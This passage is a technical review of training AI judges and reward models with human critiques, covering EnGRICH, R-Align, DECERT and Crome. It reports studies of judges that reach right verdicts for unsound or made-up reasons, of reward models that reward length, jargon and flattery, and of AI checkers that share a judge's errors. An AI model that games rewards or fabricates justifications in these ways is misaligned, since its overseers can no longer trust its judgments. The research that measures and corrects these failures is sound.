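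The fall to 0.05% may reflect a change in wording as much as a change in judgment. The human reasons name a response and a specific fault, so the judge could have learned that form without always learning which faults matter. In creative writing, which was outside the training data, the share of human reasons the judge matched was only 1.4 points higher than before training. Nearly all of its advantage over the outcome-only judge in that domain came from the outcome-only judge's 7-point decline.

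### EnGRICH: turning human critiques into checklists

RM-NLHF and rationale consistency both reduce a human critique to a number. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps more of the critique's content by turning it into a checklist.

A model called the rubric generator reads a prompt and two responses, and lists one to five points that a good critique should cover. It starts by learning from checklists that a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, derived from human critiques. It can then write checklists for pairs that have no human critique. A verifier model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If the counts are m, u and e, the critique's score is

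q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. The judge receives a reward of 1 + 0.5q for a right verdict, which here is about 1.29, and 0 for a wrong one.

The checklist also helps when the judge gets a pair wrong in all eight attempts. All eight rewards are then 0, so the judge would normally learn nothing from the pair. EnGRICH shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist, but not the right answer, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one, and EnGRICH trains the judge to produce that critique without the hints.

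The rubric generator continues to train alongside the judge. It gets a higher reward when its checklists give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. On pairs with a human critique, its reward also increases when its checklist ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as the human-derived checklist does. After training, the judge runs without the rubric generator.

#### A comparison of methods

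Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with five other ways of training a judge. All drew on the same pool of 60,000 pairs, but two of the methods could use only the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pairs available | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
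| DPO on the judge's own right and wrong judgments | 60,000 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier methods did worse here than in their own papers. RM-NLHF beat outcome-only training by 0.3 points on one model and trailed it by 0.2 on the other. Rationale consistency tied with outcome-only training on one model and trailed it by 0.8 on the other, but used 12,000 pairs instead of 60,000. This may mean that 12,000 pairs with reasons train a judge nearly as well as 60,000 without, but Li and colleagues did not test this by running outcome-only training on the same 12,000 pairs.

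Researchers have less incentive to tune a rival's method than their own, and RM-NLHF's developers had trained on more pairs and for longer. Even so, the reruns suggest that the earlier gains depend on the model and training setup.

EnGRICH gained about three points over outcome-only training on both models, but it isn't clear how much of this came from the human critiques. When the team froze the rubric generator after its initial training on those critiques, the averages fell to 66.2 and 66.7, close to outcome-only training. The gain also depended on training the generator on ordinary preference labels.

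In another test, the team kept all 60,000 labels and varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. The judge improved with more critiques, but each one came with a checklist from Qwen3.7-Max, which the outcome-only judge did not get, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model.

The advantage carried over to optimisation. Li and colleagues trained a small language model against each judge and measured how strictly it followed instructions. The model scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the outcome-only judge, and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH. In creative writing, its score rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with the outcome-only judge and to 21.4% with EnGRICH. It reached only 18.9% with the rationale-consistency judge, so the seven-point gain in the February paper did not reappear.

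### Why grading did better than imitation

Imitating human critiques lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 1.5 points, much as it had lowered the Pairwise Justifier's accuracy in 2024. The effect on Qwen3-4B again varied by benchmark, with a six-point drop on RewardBench 2 and a five-point gain on one instruction-following benchmark. Imitation raised Gemma3-12B's average by two points, but on both models it did worse than every other kind of training.

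Most of the difference between imitation and RM-NLHF has little to do with human reasons. Switching from imitation to outcome-only training, which uses no human critiques, raised the average by 4.5 points on Qwen and 2.2 on Gemma. DPO, which doesn't use them either, gave similar gains. In these methods, the judge practises on its own critiques and finds out which ones led to the right verdict. Imitation provides no wrong examples, and it trains the judge on text that it wouldn't have written and won't have when it judges a new pair. The gap may also partly reflect the amount of data, since imitation used a fifth of the pairs.

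Grading keeps the benefits of practice and adds a comparison with the human reason. It ignores wording, whereas the imitation loss covers every token in the annotator's text. It also limits the harm from a bad human reason. Imitation trains the judge to write the mistake, but under RM-NLHF a mistaken critique can at worst lead to a bonus for the wrong reason, and the verdict still has to match the label.

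A cleaner test would use the same 12,000 pairs for imitation, outcome-only training and training with graded reasons. If training with graded reasons still worked better than outcome-only training, the improvement would be due to the reasons rather than to practice or extra data.

### When the human reason is incomplete or wrong

An annotator may miss a fault that the judge finds, and the methods score that extra point differently. RM-NLHF lowers the judge's precision if the extra point is a key argument. Under rationale consistency, the extra point doesn't affect the reward if it comes last in the list, but lowers it if it comes before a matching one. EnGRICH ignores anything outside the checklist, so it penalizes neither real faults the annotator missed nor made-up ones.

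A judge rewarded for matching annotators' reasons is still likely to miss faults that both responses share. In the Great Wall example, the annotator's reason mentions the dynasty but not the false claim about the Moon, so no method that compares the judge's critique with that reason would reward the judge for mentioning the Moon claim.

Even the best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the human points when limited to a short list of reasons. They interpret this as a sign that the models still need to improve a lot. It could also mean that annotators pick a few points from many good ones, and that another annotator would have picked others. Measuring how often two people's points match would test this. The team's creative-writing set would suit this, since three people annotated each example. The team kept 207 of the original 350 examples after removing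 those on which the annotators disagreed.

People can also invent reasons, as they did for at least 42 of the 200 swapped choices in the choice-blindness experiment. An isolated invention mostly adds noise to the bonus, because the judge can't predict it from the two responses. Inventions that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses and explain that they are "more informative", a judge can earn the bonus by giving the same explanation, and its critiques would then hide the same preference for length.

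Splitting reasons into specific claims gives some protection. "A omits the product name" is true or false whether or not it influenced the annotator, and learning to check for such omissions is useful to a judge. The JudgeBench gains suggest that enough human reasons are of this kind to be worth using. RM-NLHF's developers warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer well to data from groups with different preferences, such as people in other regions or cultures. They also think human critiques may prove unnecessary, but say this needs further research.

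### Showing human reasons to the judge

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses human reasons without grading the judge's critique. It covers AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf and may reveal private information. For 1,350 pairs of messages, annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, chose the better message, and explained their answers. When a language model in training writes new messages for the same task, an AI judge, which is not itself trained, reads those annotations before comparing the messages.

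In one test case, a user asks for an email requesting a $12,500 grant for a health fair. The agent looks up the event's costs in the bank records, which also show the organisation's account balance. GPT-5.5 included the balance in the email. Unlike the label "A is better", an annotator's comment that a funder doesn't need to know the balance would apply to any other email written for that task, including ones the annotator never saw.

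Four AI judges agreed with each other much more often on what counts as a leak when they read the annotations, with average kappa rising from 0.47 to 0.71. Judges that read the same annotations would tend to agree even if the annotations were wrong, so agreement with the researchers' own labels on 30 pairs is better evidence. The judges' average kappa with those labels rose from 0.45 with no annotations to 0.54 when they saw annotations only for the other message in the pair. The annotators' majority view had a kappa of 0.62 with those labels.

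Tamber and colleagues then trained three small language models with this judge. They compared the results with those from a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels but not their explanations. The table shows the share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Language model | Before training | Reward model without explanations | Judge that reads annotations |
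|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the judge was also given the annotators' labels and two example messages for the exact task. The reward model had neither when it scored a new message, and it was never trained on the omission labels. The judges that measured these results were also given human annotations, so they may have been biased towards models trained in the same way. Removing only the explanations from the judge's prompt would show how much they contribute. The method also needs annotations for every training task, whereas RM-NLHF and EnGRICH can extend human reasons to pairs that have none.

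## Checking a judge's reasons without human ones

RM-NLHF, rationale consistency and EnGRICH all use what annotators wrote to grade a judge's critique. Human reasons might help because they reveal when a judge merely guessed the right verdict, or because the judge can learn from them what people care about. If they help only by exposing guesses, a developer could check critiques in some other way and stop paying for human reasons. Two methods from 2026 take this approach. In R-Align, a language model writes most of the explanations that the judge must match, while DECERT doesn't require the judge to match an explanation.

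### R-Align: explanations written from the label

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgment for every pair. For most training pairs, which came with only a label, Gemini read the prompt, both responses and the label, and explained why the labelled winner was better. It was told not to choose a winner itself, and to cite tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference. HelpSteer3 pairs also come with reviewers' comments, which Gemini merged into a single judgment, treating their findings as true. *R-Align* therefore uses some human reasons, but most of its references are a model's guess at the reasons behind the label.

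A second model, the checker, picks out the decisive points in the reference, looks for them in the judge's critique, and passes or fails the critique. If the reference cites a calculation error and the critique is about tone, the critique fails. A vague critique such as "A is more detailed" also fails. In training, the judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its critique passes, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro cost too much to run at every training step, so GPT-OSS-120B was the checker during training.

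Lai and colleagues first used Gemini to check two existing judges, the specialised judge RRM-32B and the general model Qwen3-14B. The two were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B gave many more correct verdicts for unsound reasons.

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B: accuracy | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B: accuracy | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| RRM-32B: correct verdicts that were unsound | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
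| Qwen3-14B: correct verdicts that were unsound | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

"Unsound" here means that the critique didn't match Gemini's reference, so the rates depend on Gemini's view of each pair. Gemini 3 Pro's own critiques had the lowest rates of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 12.4% on HelpSteer3, but 26.1% when Wang and colleagues compared its critiques directly with human ones for RM-NLHF. People checked 53 of Gemini's pass-or-fail decisions and mostly agreed (F1 of 0.90), but they worked from the same references, so their agreement doesn't show that the references were right.

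### Do sounder judges train better models?

Lai and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, against each of these two judges. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM-32B, it collapsed. The two judges also differ in size and training, so unsound critiques may not be the only cause.

The team then looked at seven judges: these two, Qwen3-8B, and four they had trained. They measured how often each judge gave a correct verdict with a sound critique. This share correlated with the trained language model's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while verdict accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

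Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for sound verdicts and 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy. Soundness is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but six judges built on two base models are weak evidence for a general rule.

The comparison between R-Align and outcome-only training is better controlled, because the two used the same pairs and settings.

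| Judge | Unsound correct verdicts (HelpSteer3) | Average score of the language model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge training | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome only | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome only | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The language model scored 53.9 before training. R-Align beat outcome-only training by 2.1 points with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger. The gains were largest in open-ended chat. On Arena Hard v2, for example, the score rose from 53.1 to 59.5 with the smaller judge. But with the same judge, the score on one instruction-following test fell from 30.3 to 26.9. Extra length probably doesn't explain the gains, because the team penalised responses much longer than a reference answer.

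The R-Align judges also had help from Gemini's references, which the outcome-only judges didn't. Those references can describe errors that a small judge would never find by itself, and training on the pass marks transfers some of that knowledge to the judge. The gain may therefore come partly from a stronger model's knowledge.

### DECERT: checking the argument itself

Scoring a judge's critique by its similarity to a human reference can penalize valid critiques and reward ones that rest on a false claim. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the reference in *Judging the Justification*. Their method, DECERT, has the judge write a "decision certificate". For each criterion that matters, the certificate gives a checkable observation about each response and names a winner or a tie. The certificate then combines these results into a verdict using fixed weights, which for code and science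 are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for instruction following, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

Each certificate gets three scores between 0 and 1.

- Soundness measures whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the certificate addresses with valid claims. A separate model lists up to six such issues for each pair, without seeing the certificate.
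- Decision support measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict.

For decision support, each criterion has a value between −1 (the other response is better) and 1 (the chosen response is better). A criterion that the certificate leaves out could have any value in that range. DECERT therefore uses the lowest possible weighted sum, m, and calculates the score as (1 + m)/2.

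Suppose a judge picks response A on a science question and establishes only that A is more correct. Then m = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the score is 0.40. If the judge also establishes that the responses tie on everything else, m is 0.40 and the score is 0.70. Contrastive reasons usually omit points on which the responses tie, so DECERT gives them lower scores unless the judge states the ties.

The overall quality Q is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so high scores on two can't hide a very low score on the third. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly says 6.62 hours. Response B makes a unit conversion error and gets about five minutes. Two certificates pick A. One identifies the conversion error and gets a Q of 0.98. The other calls the five-minute answer "factually correct", prefers A mostly for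 its presentation, and gets 0.49. Both get full marks for decision support, so checking only that a reason fits its verdict would have missed the second certificate's error.

#### Training on pairs with the same verdict

For each pair of responses, the team collected eight certificates, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o, and ranked them by

total = (O + 0.5Q) / 1.5,

where O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a well-argued mistake never beats a poorly argued correct answer. If the eight verdicts differ, the best and worst certificates form a training pair. If all eight are right, the best and worst still form a pair, provided their Q scores differ by more than 0.25. Outcome-only training would learn nothing from that second group, which supplied about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs. The judge first learns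 to imitate the best certificates and then trains on the pairs with DPO.

DECERT's training data came from HelpSteer3, without the human reasons. On that dataset's test pairs, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.2% to 71.5% for Qwen3-8B. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include the benefit of training on ordinary labels. The team also compared DECERT with outcome-only training on the same data source, using two benchmarks from outside the training data.

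| Test | Llama: outcome only | Llama: DECERT | Qwen: outcome only | Qwen: DECERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 39.1% | 42.6% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The JudgeBench gains amount to 12 or 13 more pairs judged correctly out of 350. R-Align's judge, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 72.8% and 48.6% on the same tests. That is about level with the outcome-only Qwen judge, though R-Align's judge was trained on different data.

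Adding the same-verdict pairs to outcome-only training raised Llama's RM-Bench accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9%, counting a judgment as correct only if it was right in both orders. But when the team built the training data with an ordinary average of the three scores instead of the cube root, accuracy was 43.0%, lower than with no same-verdict pairs. Either the choice of pairs matters a great deal, or results vary a lot from run to run.

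Sun and colleagues tested only the judges and did not train a language model against them. They also did not rank the same certificates by how well they matched HelpSteer3's human reasons, which would have shown directly whether the human reasons add anything.

### A sound reason that people don't share

A reason is sound if it is true and supports the verdict, and shared if people would also treat it as decisive. DECERT is fairly good at detecting unsound reasons. When researchers planted flaws in 2,000 certificates, the DECERT score dropped noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence, 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, and 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also dropped for 16.5% to 20.5% of certificates after harmless edits.

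None of this tests whether people would weigh the considerations in the same way. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from a site where users compare two AI-written analyses of their own data. One task involved survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes to happen, often when it hasn't happened yet for some subjects. The user preferred the report with better charts, and three AI judges chose the other. Two of the judges gave good statistical reasons: the report they chose handled those incomplete cases properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

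A certificate for the judges' choice could pass every DECERT check. With the science weights, the more rigorous report wins on correctness and loses on clarity, for a net score of 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 in its favour. Someone who cared more about clarity than correctness could accept every observation and still choose the clearer report.

The user isn't necessarily right. In 37 comparisons where the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures, users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, and the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. A developer may well want the judges' priorities for reports like these. The case for letting a judge's priorities override people's is weaker for a joke or a message of sympathy.

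The coverage score is the part of DECERT that comes closest to measuring priorities, but it relies on a model's list of what matters. On 500 examples with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini, which DECERT used to make that list, found only 29% of the issues people had identified, and GPT-4o found 30%. Both models are old, but the newer ones that Wang and colleagues tested also missed most of the points people had raised.

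Still, checking soundness seems to bring a judge's reasons somewhat closer to human ones. On the human checklists from the rationale-consistency study, untrained Llama scored 0.206 for matching people's points. DECERT training raised the score to 0.262, or 0.221 without the same-verdict pairs, even though the training used no human reasons.

Ordinary labels might supply some of the missing priorities. Cao and colleagues found that even when two judges gave clear answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Relearning only the attribute weights raised average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. If a judge already uses the right attributes, human choices may be enough to set their weights. Written reasons would then be most useful for identifying missing attributes.

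### When the checker makes the same mistake

An AI checker can also miss an error because it makes the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a judge and a checker each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1%, and the checker misses one in ten of the judge's errors. If ρ is 0.56, both accept about 6%, and the checker misses six in ten.

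A correlation of 0.56 is realistic, at least for verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found this average correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but the judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Using a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation across providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). The errors of strong and weak judges were much less correlated (0.07), but the weak judges were right only 66% of the time, so using one as a checker would add independence but greatly reduce accuracy.

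Consistency checks miss errors that don't produce a contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger contradicts itself, which anyone can catch without knowing the answer. A model that accepts only the second statement is wrong but consistent. Similarly, a judge that has a date wrong can write a certificate in which everything follows from that date, and a checker with the same error would pass it. DECERT's planted flaws don't test this, because they are edits to the certificate rather than mistakes the checker would also make.

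A checker can also share the judge's tastes. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time across 30 pairs, and four of the five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. A checker with the same preference might readily accept formatting as a good reason.

The wording of the check also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested AI judges on explanations of why a request had been refused. The judges rated the reasons as correct in 84% to 89% of cases, and these ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the requester from those that wouldn't. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna told the two apart almost perfectly. DECERT's questions about single claims are similarly specific. A broad question did badly in the RM-NLHF study too, where GPT-5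 mini correctly assessed 24 of 49 critiques by itself and 42 when it could compare their main arguments with a human critique.

A judge may give a sound reason that did not produce its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that AI judges of summaries often made up justifications to fit labels the researchers had altered. In a related test for DECERT, Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. Llama's critiques reflected the change in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. Its reasons had become more responsive to the evidence, but its verdicts could still depend on something the critiques left out.

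## Turning reasons into feature preferences and counterfactual pairs

An annotator's reason also implies how edits to the responses should affect the choice. If the annotator chose response A because it gives the right date, changing the date should change the choice, but changing the length should not. Developers can train a reward model on such edited responses, and can use similar edits to test what a trained reward model rewards.

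### Comparing features as well as examples

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, developed the idea using simple objects such as imaginary mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. A person says which of two mushrooms is better, then which has the better colour, smell and so on. The person also describes in words which features mattered.

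The reward model gives each feature its own reward and adds these up. Its loss is

loss = (1 − β) × example loss + β × feature loss.

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses. The example loss compares whole mushrooms, and the feature loss compares them one feature at a time. β sets the balance between the two losses, and a value of 0.5 worked best.

The written description supplies further training data. The learner treats any feature the person didn't mention as having no effect on the choice, so swapping that feature's values between the two mushrooms should not change the choice.

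Suppose each mushroom has only two features, poison content and size. Mushroom A is (0, 1), mushroom B is (10, 2), and the person prefers A because it has no poison. Swapping the sizes gives A′ = (0, 2) and B′ = (10, 1), and the learner adds this pair to the data with A′ as the winner. The table shows the probability of the labelled winner under two possible rewards.

| Reward | A against B | A′ against B′ |
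|---|---|---|
| −0.2 per unit of poison | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −2 per unit of size | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The original choice fits both rewards equally well, as in the correctness-or-length example. Adding the swapped pair leaves the average loss at 0.127 for the poison reward but raises it to 1.127 for the size reward. The number of extra pairs grows quickly with the number of features. If a person mentions one feature out of six and the mushrooms differ on all the others, one choice yields 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra pairs, one for each way to swap some or all of the other five features.

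In simulations with error-free answers, combining feature comparisons with swaps took fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than choices alone or either addition by itself. The advantage was largest when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues plot the learning curves but don't quantify the difference. They also tested the method on flight bookings, using descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again learned faster than choices alone.

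They then tried the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. The full method again learned faster than the one that used choices alone. People who answered the full set of questions did not take significantly longer than people who only chose between mushrooms. People who compared features without describing what mattered did take longer, even though they had less to do than those who answered the full set. The timings are weak evidence because the groups were so small.

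Participants also judged the mushrooms by a scoring rule they were given, not by their own tastes. The researchers trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so anyone who read the rule correctly could give the right reason. The study therefore can't show whether people can name what drives their own preferences, which the work on choice blindness and PRISM puts in doubt.

### When an unmentioned feature still matters

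People may leave a feature out of their reasons because both items share it. Suppose neither mushroom is poisonous and the person picks the zestier one. Both have a value of zero for poison, so swapping those values changes nothing. The method is harmless here only because Peng and colleagues chose a cautious version that uses just the values in the pair.

They also describe a bolder version, which treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant in general and lets it take any value. This could create a pair in which a zesty, poisonous mushroom is preferred to a mild, safe one. Using this version on language-model responses would be risky, because contrastive reasons tend to omit whatever the two responses share.

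A pair that differs on the shared feature would reveal more, as in the Great Wall example. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on teaching robots from preferences, proposes that the robot tell people which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those.

A feature may also go unmentioned because it matters less than the one the person named. Suppose a correct date gives response A a lead of 2, and four unmentioned features each add 0.6, for a total lead of 4.4. Swapping all four changes the lead to 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so B′ should now win, but the method still labels A′ the winner. Swapping only one leaves a lead of 3.2 and a correct label. Even then, the extra pairs push the weights on unmentioned features towards zero. Since annotators usually name only one or two features, the learner would undervalue the rest.

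In other cases, annotators may not know that a feature influenced them, as may have happened with length in the PRISM data. The learner would wrongly treat the feature as having had no effect on them, and the swapped pairs would train the reward model to ignore it. The developer wants the reward model to ignore the feature if it is only a shortcut.

Swapping features is much harder in text. A mushroom's colour is a separate entry in a list, so it can be swapped on its own, but Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily swap a property such as toxicity between two responses. Toxicity may run through every sentence, and removing it can change the length, the tone and the facts. Peng and colleagues also note that some preferences don't break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about colour, size or bounce.

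A reason can also set the strength of a label, without any editing. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated racing car. People compared two clips and said whether they had based their choice on safety. In one suggested setting, a choice made for safety gets a label of 1 and an ordinary choice gets 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 fits best when the two clips' total rewards differ by about 1.1, while a label of 1 fits better the more they differ. The safety reasons could make the car drive more safely, though this sometimes reduced its performance.

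### Letting a model choose what to change

Language models can now do much of the editing that Peng and colleagues thought would be difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method in which a language model lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The original should rank above a degraded version and below an improved one.

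These edits are imperfect. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the new pair could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome counters this with pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers, original or edited, and attaches both to an unrelated question. If someone asks how to bake bread, two answers about a treaty are equally useless, however long they are. For a score difference d, the loss on a tie is

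tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 when they differ by 2. A reward model that favours the longer treaty answer therefore has a higher loss than one that scores both answers equally.

With these ties, nobody has to list the shortcut features in advance. But a reward model could satisfy them by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score while still favouring longer answers among the relevant ones, and only a test on relevant answers can rule this out.

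#### Results on altered text

Srivastava and colleagues used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's tasks in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also trains on artificial pairs. In the runs below, they used Gemma-3-27B for the editing.

| Method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative drop |
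|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.6% | 60.0% | 26% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 22% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20% |

Crome was the most accurate on both tests, but it lost a fifth of its accuracy on the altered text. It led RRM by 2.6 points on the original text and 3.2 points on the altered text, so most of the 3.2-point lead came from better accuracy in general.

The choice of editor also mattered. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench and led RRM by 5.3 points, about twice its lead with the other editor. Srivastava and colleagues think the method's strength doesn't come only from the editor's knowledge. Crome helped with both editors, but these figures suggest that the editor accounts for a good part of the gain.

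Crome also beat the ordinary reward model in best-of-N selection. Gemma-2-9B wrote responses to RewardBench's prompts, each reward model picked one per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With four responses to choose from, Crome's pick won 28.1% of comparisons, the ordinary reward model's won 13.9%, and the rest were ties. With 32 responses, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome won about twice as often in both cases, so its relative advantage did not shrink when there were more responses to choose from.

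Training with ties worked better than training without them, but no type of tie was best on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Attaching answers to unrelated questions gave the highest score on RewardBench. Rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content, then labeling the two a tie, worked better on reWordBench.

In Crome, a model lists the attributes that generally make an answer to a given question good, and annotators don't name any. An annotator may have chosen an answer for other reasons. Crome's results support training on counterfactual pairs, but they don't show that human reasons would improve the pairs.

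### How far reward models depart from people

Developers need to know what people think of a feature to decide whether a reward model should ignore it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

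People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. The team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public Skywork data. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority choice on 39.4% of pairs.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred lists 89.5% of the time, and people did so at a similar rate. The reward models and people also chose the flattering version at similar rates but disagreed on about 41% of those pairs, so similar overall rates can hide many different choices. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

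Some of these preferences may come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at 0.36 with the reward models' choices on the edited pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices.

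#### What retraining repaired

The team then looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature to prefer the original chosen response to the altered one. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column.

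| Feature | Choosing the version with the feature | Disagreeing with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Retraining made the reward models choose responses with each feature less often, but it clearly brought them closer to human judgments only on vagueness and jargon. The vagueness result is somewhat less certain because three of the researchers made those human judgments. RewardBench scores barely changed, so retraining did little harm to general accuracy.

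The poor result for lists may be due to how the team built the pairs. They are not strictly counterfactual, because the two responses already differed in quality and the team always added the feature to the worse one. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That is appropriate for vagueness, which people disliked, but people liked lists, and the reward models' preference for them had been about right. Training on Crome's ties would teach a reward model to ignore the feature, which would also be wrong for lists.

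Annotators' reasons could help a developer decide which features to discourage. Most participants in this study had to write a short justification for each choice, but the retraining used only the five features the team had picked in advance.

### Explaining a reward model's own choices

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons, but an overseer can edit the responses and see how the scores change. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) make the preferred response worse, or the other one better, along one attribute at a time. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual.

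In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred response vague lowers its score, but it still beats the alternative, so this edit is a semifactual. Editing the response to encourage cheating makes it lose, so that edit is a counterfactual. The choice therefore depended more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, at least for edits of this size.

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o edit responses along 15 preset attributes. On two datasets of short responses, they found edits to both the winner and the loser that flipped the choice in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer, the figure was 33%. Two other editing methods reached at most 26% on any dataset.

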